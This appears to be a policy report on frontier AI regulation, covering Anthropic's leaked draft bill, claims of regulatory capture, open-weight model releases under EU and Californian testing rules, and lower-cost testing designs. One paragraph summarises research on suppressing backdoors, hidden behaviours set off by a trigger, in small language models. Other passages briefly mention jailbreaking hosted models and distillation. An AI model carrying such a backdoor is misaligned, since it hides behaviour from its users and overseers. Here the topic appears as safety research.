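On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

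The draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June. The framework suggested licensing evaluators, rating them, and assigning them to companies at random so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's, but thinks Anthropic's business interests won.

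Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He defended a meaningful burden of proof as protection against abuse but promised to narrow the clause overriding state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, writing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a regulator must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

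On 7 December Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is poor evidence of his intentions, though it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were willing to offer Congress.

The draft suggests a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks describes. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the draft would have made it much harder to block a model on safety grounds. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the company was mainly protecting itself. The draft would also have protected open-weight developers, because a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe in court would find it difficult to stop an open release too. If Anthropic had wanted officials to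 exclude its open competitors, it would have had reason to make blocking easy.

### The November essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. One suggested limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps towards the plan.

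Most of this would affect the companies in front. Amodei had written in August that the pacing he favoured would slow the best models without constraining those catching up. In the worked example on raising rivals' costs, a rule that binds only the leader lowers the leader's profit. If all the leaders slow down together, however, each keeps its position and may save on computing. Such an agreement between competitors could also break antitrust law, which is presumably why the labs asked for an antitrust bill. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress had already written one by September. But an agreement among the leaders would give open-weight followers time to catch up unless it bound them too. The 60 to 90 days would be a particular problem for an open-weight developer at the frontier, which would probably have to delay publication because it cannot stop other people from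 using published weights for AI research.

In September, Sacks told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and not to pretend they needed permission. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was coolly received outside Anthropic.

Karpf (2026) made a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make other companies adopt practices it already has. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, since they would earn far less than the company employees working beside them and might hope to join them. Both points are reasonable. The first would apply to almost any company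 that adopts a safety practice and then asks for a law requiring it, whether it wanted an advantage or thought the practice worked.

### What the opponents stand to gain

Nvidia, which put together the July letter on open weights, sells the chips that open models run on. The letter argued that open weights create competition among cloud, chip and application companies as well as model developers. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, agrees and expects an open model to become infrastructure for software, much as Linux did for the internet. Nvidia would profit from that, but the argument may still be correct.

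Nvidia's interests are mixed, however. It also sells chips to closed labs, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A testing requirement that only moved customers from open models to closed ones might cost Nvidia little. It would lose more if rules slowed the whole industry, or if closed labs replaced its chips with their own.

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in Mistral, Thinking Machines and OpenAI. The firm says it worries about the burden on startups, but it had other objections to SB 53, which exempts most startups from its larger duties. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law took account of startups' needs but still objected, mainly because it regulated how companies develop AI and because a state had passed it. The firm may sincerely believe that 50 different state laws would be harmful, but it also owns part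 of a company that such laws cover.

### Checking the theory's predictions

| What a company would do to burden rivals | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Ask for a low coverage threshold | Anthropic proposed $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and objected to a lower line in SB 1047 |
| Oppose exemptions for weak open models | Amodei supports testing open models as they approach the frontier |
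| Resist rules that bind the leader most | OpenAI and Google resisted the stricter Massachusetts bill; Anthropic backed it, but its leaked draft protected leaders from being blocked |
| Oppose help with the cost of tests | Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators |
| Want the rules to reach foreign rivals | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese developers |

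Only the last row clearly fits the theory. In June Anthropic also wrote to a Senate committee accusing Alibaba, a leading publisher of open weights, of the largest known distillation attack against Anthropic. These efforts could directly hurt open-weight competitors, but they concern distillation, chips and national security, so they are better evidence about trade policy than about testing. Amodei also opposed a ban on American businesses using open models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most.

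The third row supports a simpler explanation, that companies try to avoid costs. OpenAI and Google could afford to comply with a stricter Massachusetts law and might have gained from it, but they did not want it. One reason may be that $500 million thresholds exempt most of their weaker rivals.

Google and OpenAI's signatures on the July letter are also weak evidence against a shared strategy. Both companies signed only after their absence had made the news, and signing required no commitment on testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models. OpenAI has not explained how open releases would fit into that framework, and until it does, its support for them commits it to little.

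### Capture by weak rules

Researchers who study AI policy have worried more about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 influence over academic research.

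The study records what 17 people believed before any of the American frontier laws had passed, and it doesn't measure how much influence companies had. It is still useful because regulatory capture can produce weaker rules as well as heavier ones. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels and Anthropic's draft bill both fit the pattern that worried the experts, not the claim that closed labs want heavy rules to drive out open ones.

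### What would prove a motive

A company can benefit from a rule it supports for other reasons. Anthropic would gain if customers trusted tested models more, but it would also ask for tests if it feared what its models could do. Its support for testing therefore doesn't show which motive it has, and its executives may have both without knowing which matters more. Motives can also differ within a company, as Amodei's account of the draft suggests.

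Internal documents could separate them. The most useful would be a company's estimate, written before it took a position, of how many competitors a rule would remove or how far it could then raise prices. Successive drafts of a proposal would also help, especially if they showed that someone had lowered a threshold to include a named rival, or deleted an exemption for open models after the safety staff had accepted it. Emails to legislators would show whether the company asked for the same things in private as in public. A hostile memo by one employee would still prove little, as the Federal Trade Commission found with the oil companies, unless it had changed what the company asked for.

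Such documents seldom become public except through leaks, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The OpenAI papers that Time obtained and Anthropic's draft bill are two that became public. In each, the company was trying to reduce its own obligations.

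## Open-weight releases since the rules took effect

Open-weight developers have kept releasing stronger models since the EU's testing duties began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Meta, which had turned towards closed models, has started publishing weights again. But most of these releases came from China or probably fell below the legal thresholds, so they are weak evidence of how a testing duty affects a developer that has to obey it.

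### The releases and the thresholds

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing went into training many models. The table combines its figures with later releases. "No" in the last column means the estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Date | Model | Developer | Estimated operations | EU testing duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
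| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai, China | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | Unknown | Probably not |
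| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15 July 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines, US | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Unknown | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | Unknown | Probably not |
| 18 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | Unknown | Possibly |
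| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Unknown | Unknown |

The "probably not" entries are based on model size. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). By the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, more than three times the text used for Llama 3.1 405B. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters and would reach the EU threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, which is possible for a company with Meta's resources. It would need ten times as many tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

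None of the models with compute estimates comes near the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations either. SB 53 still requires Meta, as a large developer, to have a safety framework, but it doesn't require a published risk summary for a model below that threshold. Only the last four releases came after the European Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The computing used to train open models did not fall when the EU's duties began. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 took an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about the same as the open models of that autumn. The larger fall came earlier, at the end of 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the computing that Llama 3.1 405B had taken a few months before. DeepSeek used a design that activates only part of the model for each token and so needs less computing. Chinese developers are also short of chips. DeepSeek's founder told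 investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open-weight models*.

As of mid-October, Reflection AI had announced its first model, Beam, and Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4, but neither had published the weights (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). These delays are not good evidence of a regulatory burden, since Moonshot also waited eleven days between announcing K3 and publishing it in full (Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026).

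### How far open models lag behind

If testing rules were holding open models back, open models should be falling further behind closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long open models take to match the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison with 17 benchmarks. UK AISI measures only hacking. Epoch AI also gives a figure for hacking in *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

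| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
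| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of open models' general lag grew by a month around the time SB 53 took effect, but the measurement is too rough for that to mean much. In April 2026 the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. The difference between public and private benchmarks matters more, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates of the lag may be too low. After K3 appeared, Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* cited analysts who said China's lag was down to "weeks", but the British and American government tests of hacking did not support this.

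All these figures compare closed models with the best open ones, which are Chinese, so they could miss a decline among American open-weight developers. Those developers were already behind their Chinese counterparts before SB 53. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises a Stanford analysis, reports that 22 releases from five Chinese labs outranked the best American open model on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam have since roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

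### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to spring 2026, more than any other country's. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were all Chinese. Open models handled almost a third of AI requests on the hosting platform Vercel in June. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers, or download it repeatedly for tests. The platforms' request data are a better measure but cover only their own customers, many of whom are developers looking for low prices.

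On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a more detailed account of a few companies. Their committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one would take up to six months.

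Anysphere had built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an outside developer noticed. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. A study that measured this competition by revenue would therefore miss much of it.

The chairmen attribute the adoption of Chinese AI to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they found no competitive open American alternative, and that the best American open model ranked tenth in the comparison they used. Their explanations include Chinese state support and distillation of American models. They do not blame American safety testing in any of their five main findings.

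The committees chose these companies as examples, so the companies' experience does not show how common such use is. The chairmen also wanted to warn about Chinese technology, but their figures on Airbnb and DoorDash came from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on China.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

Critics of EU regulation often cite models that Europeans are not allowed to use. Meta's licences for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was about data protection. They had asked it to pause training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

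The AI Act's testing duty is an unlikely cause, since both releases came before it took effect. Meta also let Europeans use the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was far above the EU's threshold, while it withheld Llama 3.2 models with 90 billion parameters or fewer. If Meta had been avoiding safety tests, it would have withheld the larger model.

Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Britain has no general law requiring tests of AI models, so the AI Act cannot fully explain these exclusions. Other possible reasons include data protection, copyright and, in the EU, reluctance to publish the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. The exclusions are evidence that European law as a whole can deprive Europeans of access to open models, but not that safety testing does.

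### Meta closes and reopens

Meta became known for open models with Llama in 2023. In mid-2025 it delayed its largest model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, as AI Frontiers reported. It released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto for open source (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, days after introducing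 a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

The AI Frontiers commentary describes computing thresholds as a "regulatory cliff" that discourages open releases near the frontier. The timing of Meta's decisions doesn't fit this explanation well. Meta turned towards closed models before SB 53 had passed, and it published Muse Spark Open ten weeks after the EU could begin imposing fines. Closing a model wouldn't have exempted it either, since SB 53 and the EU's testing duties apply equally to closed models. The argument is more convincing for duties that are harder to meet with open weights, such as reducing risks after release, and Meta may have weighed those privately.

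Commercial explanations are at least as plausible. Press reports in 2025 attributed Behemoth's delay to disappointing performance. Selling access also recovers training costs more easily than publishing weights does. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that leading labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

Muse Spark Open's licence suggests that revenue mattered to Meta. Companies with monthly revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement to use the model in their products, and Lambert compares this with other developers' efforts to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Moonshot and other Chinese developers have imposed similar terms, and Alibaba has kept several of its strongest Qwen models closed. American testing law barely applies to these companies, so it can hardly explain their similar choices.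 Competition can also lead developers to release models openly. Baidu's chief executive had advocated closed models, but the success of open rivals led the company to publish its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. Lambert thinks the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with this extra training, which would have lowered its score on a widely used capability index by one point. Meta released the weights before its full evaluation report was ready, so the paperwork evidently did not delay the release.

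Meta now releases the weights of models weaker than its best and sells access to the best. OpenAI did the same in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. EU law already required OpenAI to test GPT-5, so it would have had little reason to avoid releasing a second covered model. OpenAI more likely kept its open model weaker because it wanted to protect sales of GPT-5, considered an open release at that level too risky, or both.

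### When only some developers have to test

If Moonshot and Z.ai ignore a testing duty, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI still have to pay for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic still face Chinese competition. As in the worked example, the closed labs then pay for their own tests and cannot raise their prices. Price competition is already strong. UK AISI spent about $85 on a long simulated hacking run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' list prices, a run would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

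Such a rule could also make users less safe. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. If testing costs stopped a Western developer from releasing a model, many of those users would probably choose a Chinese model that may have had less thorough testing.

The chairmen's recommendations would protect American developers more directly than a testing law. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. The ban would benefit both open-weight and closed American developers. Chinese competition could also weaken without American action, since Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. But already public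 weights would remain available, and People's Daily was still celebrating new releases in late November in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

### What a causal study would need

A researcher who wanted to measure the effect of a testing duty would need to know what developers would have released without it. The usual method is to compare the change among covered developers with the change among similar developers that are not covered:

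effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before).

A study of the rules' effect on open releases could measure the number of releases, the months between a closed model and its open version, or the capability gap between the two. The last two would be better than a count, because a developer might keep publishing small models while withholding large ones.

Chinese developers, the obvious comparison group, are a poor one because chip shortages, state support and the threat of American sanctions affected them over the same period, and EU law covers them too. The "before" period also has no clear end, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and developers had more than a year to adjust their plans before the duties began.

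There are also too few covered developers to detect a law's effect quickly from release counts. If they normally publish six major open models a year between them, random variation alone would produce four or fewer in about 29% of years. Even if a testing law cut releases by a third, to four a year, detecting the fall would take several years of data.

Comparing developers just above and just below a threshold would avoid some of these problems, as it did for small listed companies under Sarbanes-Oxley. The open models with published estimates used about half the EU's training compute threshold or less, so they do not cluster just below it. Those estimates stop in January 2026, however, and later models may be closer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which may eventually be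 enough for such a study.

The releases since August 2025 are good evidence against the claim that these laws would quickly end open-weight development, but nobody can yet tell whether the rules had no effect or a moderate one. Without the rules, Meta might have published Muse Spark Open earlier, or published a stronger model. A startup that dropped its plans for a large open model would not appear in any list of releases. The rules have also hardly been enforced, and New York's and Illinois's don't begin until 2027, so the releases cannot show what stricter or better-enforced tests would do.

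## Ways to test at lower cost to small and open developers

If two rules would prevent the same amount of harm but one costs small and open-weight developers far less, safety cannot be the reason for choosing the more expensive one. Competition and trade law both use this comparison, known as the less-restrictive-alternative test. When an American court weighs an agreement between companies under the "rule of reason", the challenger can win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. World Trade Organization rules forbid technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health.

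The trade version fits AI testing better because it accepts safety as an aim, which American antitrust law may not. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that courts can weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

Anyone can apply the test without knowing what a rule's supporters were thinking. If supporters don't back a cheaper rule that is equally safe, the extra burden needs another explanation, though not necessarily a commercial one. They may think the cheaper rule is harder to enforce, or may never have heard of it. The White House's response to Kimi K3 is an example. Stout points out that the government complained about fraudulent access to a closed model and smuggled chips, both of which officials could pursue without restricting open weights.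 The restrictions they considered on Chinese open models therefore needed another reason, such as K3's hacking ability.

### Thresholds set by capability

Under a capability threshold, developers pay for a short set of standard hacking and biology tests, and only models that score high on them go through the full testing programme. If the short tests cost $36,000, the estimate for nine repeated benchmarks, they would take 0.036% of a $100 million budget.

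The August federal framework uses such a threshold for closed models. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might leave out SpaceX and Meta, whose models were less capable.

Developers may object that they can't plan for the cost, because before training they know how much computing they will use but not how the model will score. The method is also somewhat less safe, since short tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and users can later make a model more capable with better tools. A low threshold would reduce this risk but send more harmless models through the full programme.

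### Tests that the government pays for

CAISI and UK AISI already test some open-weight models at public expense. A law could have them test small developers' models before release, or pay someone else to do it. At the high estimate of $16 million for an open release, ten releases a year would cost taxpayers $160 million. Waiving an agency's fees would cost much less but would leave small developers with most of the burden, as it does small drug companies.

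The FRONTIER Act would instead make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article by supporters of the bill, argues that the government should not just fund CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". That is a reason to let private organisations develop tests, but the government could still pay for a startup's verifier. For now, who pays matters mainly for the bill's yearly audit, because only the largest companies would need a verifier.

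Outside testing has critics no matter who pays for it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice fears that the bill's audits and data sharing would expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thinks the bill will achieve little without federal staff to enforce it. Staffing would be an even bigger problem for free government tests. If a government institute can test only a few models at a time, developers would save money but have to wait. Legislators could let developers release a model if the institute missed a deadline, as American law did for new drugs before 1962, but some models would then be released untested.

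### Results shared within a model family

When many models derive from one base, their developers could rely on the base model's test results and run only the short tests themselves. European chemical companies share data on a substance in a similar way. If testing the base cost $16 million and testing each of 20 derivatives cost $36,000, the total would be $16.7 million, compared with $336 million for full programmes on all 21 models. However, a derivative with a lot of further training may have abilities that the base lacked and the short tests miss.

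The base developer still pays $16 million, and competing cloud companies can host its weights without paying any of it. Legislators could require large hosts to contribute, as chemical companies must when they use each other's data. If the developer and ten hosts split the cost evenly, each would pay about $1.5 million. Hosts would probably object. The charge would also have to apply to imported models, or hosts would have a reason to prefer them.

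*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that frontier labs share small models instead of results. Within three months of releasing a frontier model, each lab would have to publish an "analog", a model trained on the same data with 0.5 to 5% as many parameters. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog. The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost the lab about $93,000.

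Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a way to suppress a backdoor (hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a model with half a billion parameters. The method cut the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to under 5% when transferred to models three and six times as large, which are still tiny by frontier standards. Small analogs of large models might make it cheaper to develop tests and safeguards, but they can't replace a test of the full model, because a small model's failure at a dangerous task is no evidence that a large one would fail. Closed labs that worry about distillation would probably oppose the idea.

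### Staged release

An open-weight developer can sell access to a model on its own servers while testers work, and publish the weights afterwards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a release that starts with a limited group of users, widens to monitored public access, and may end with publication. Before publication, customers can also fine-tune the model on the company's servers. The early stages give defenders time to repair their systems, let vetted researchers examine the model's inner workings, and show the company how people try to misuse it.

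Before publishing its Inkling models in July, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test them. It also trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they were no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. In November it offered a new model only on its own servers at first, and planned to release the weights a week later, after outside testing (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

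The developer pays for the tests but can sell hosted access while they run, and can charge more for it because no competing host has the weights yet. This helps companies that already run a hosting service, but a university group or a non-profit such as Ai2 might have to build one or wait for the tests to finish.

Staging a release is only slightly less safe than testing before any release, although early customers may jailbreak the hosted model or distil it. The danger is that developers or officials will conclude too much from a trial that reveals few problems, because hosted users face filters and monitoring that disappear when the weights are public. The extra time also helps defenders less if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

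A staged-release law would have to specify when the last stage begins. Thinking Machines wants to consider whether society's defences are ready, but admits that it has not worked out how to measure this. *Beyond the Binary* would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. A startup that can test its own model still cannot prove that hospitals and power companies have repaired their software. In July, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and a staged-release law could fairly be described as such a ban if its last stage never came.

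### Legal protection in return for testing

Open-weight developers fear lawsuits over what other people do with their models. A safe harbour would limit this liability for developers that completed specified tests before release. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer group, suggested a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open models in comments to the US government. The R Street Institute's *R Street suggests path for ‘navigating’ open-source AI debate* describes a proposal to vary protection with a model's risk. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would limit liability for developers that disclose their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat.

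A safe harbour would have removed much of the legal uncertainty that SB 1047 created for open developers. But developers would still pay for the tests, and victims of harms the tests missed might get no compensation. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) calls such limits on liability "a risky bet" while the risks are uncertain. Protected developers also have less reason to look for dangers the tests don't cover, so officials would need to update the tests often.

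The Manhattan Institute proposed a different trade in October. The leading labs want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The labs would pay for this, and startups that build on open models would gain a steady supply. Independent open-weight developers such as Reflection AI might lose, because they would have to compete with free models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

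### The burden that no design removes

| Design | Size | Cost recovery | Delay | Conditions that open developers can't meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Removes most of it for weaker models | The same | The same | Still apply to dangerous models |
| Government-funded tests | Removes most of it | Removes most of it | May lengthen it | Remain |
| Shared results | Helps those who modify models | Helps if hosts contribute | Shortens it for derivatives | Remain |
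| Staged release | Little effect | Helps through early sales | Reduces the loss | Remain, and readiness could become another |
| Safe harbour | Reduces legal risk, not testing costs | Little effect | Little effect | Lifts the legal duty but leaves the danger |

Money or better rules can reduce each of the other burdens, but none of these designs lets a developer recall published weights. If a test shows that an open model could help someone build a weapon, lawmakers must either accept the danger or keep the weights from the public.

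The less-restrictive-alternative test therefore gives different results for different rules. Supporters who insist that startups pay for their own tests have to explain why public funding wouldn't work as well. Those who want to withhold a model that has proved dangerous aren't rejecting an equally safe alternative, because there isn't one. They would have much more to explain if they wanted to withhold models that had passed the tests.

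### When competitors test together

Developers could also cut costs by pooling their efforts. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint tests and shared computing among the ways labs could collaborate, and says shared computing would support smaller labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models in a pilot project.

Such cooperation can raise antitrust questions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty deters companies from cooperating, especially startups with little money for legal review. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and their advice on a particular plan often takes months. The Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share safety information, has no startups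 among its members.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill the article's writers contributed to, would address this. It would protect companies that share information or assistance, including for testing, if they can prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce listed security risks. It would also let competitors agree to delay or limit a release after notifying the Justice Department. The protection for sharing explicitly excludes price-fixing and boycotts, but the bill has no such exclusion for agreements to delay. It would keep the notices secret, so an open-weight developer might not learn of an agreement that affected it. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their purpose, or whose agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

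Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. AI companies could do this by agreeing on a test that only models with hosted filters can pass.

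In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Joint testing probably needs less protection from antitrust law than a joint slowdown. Companies can develop tests together, publish them for any developer to use, and still decide separately when to release their models. If they also want to agree on release dates, they should have to explain how that would improve safety.

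### A dangerous model from a small developer

Exempting small companies would also exempt one that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, for example, spares startups by applying its transparency duties only to the largest developers. But if the training cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $174 million to train today would cost about $19 million in two years, and a startup with no revenue could raise that from investors.

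Lawmakers could exempt small developers from paperwork and audits but still require the short capability tests. A $36,000 set of tests would add about 2% to the roughly $1.7 million cost of a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If the model scored high, the government could pay for the full testing programme. Few small developers' models would score that high, so the public cost should stay modest.

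This would still miss developers who ignore the rule and people who make a published model more dangerous through fine-tuning. Fines and lawsuits do little to deter a company with few assets. Weil and Arnold see insurance as a complement to liability, and compulsory insurance could ensure there was money for victims. But the premiums would be another cost for small developers, and insurers have little experience to base prices on.
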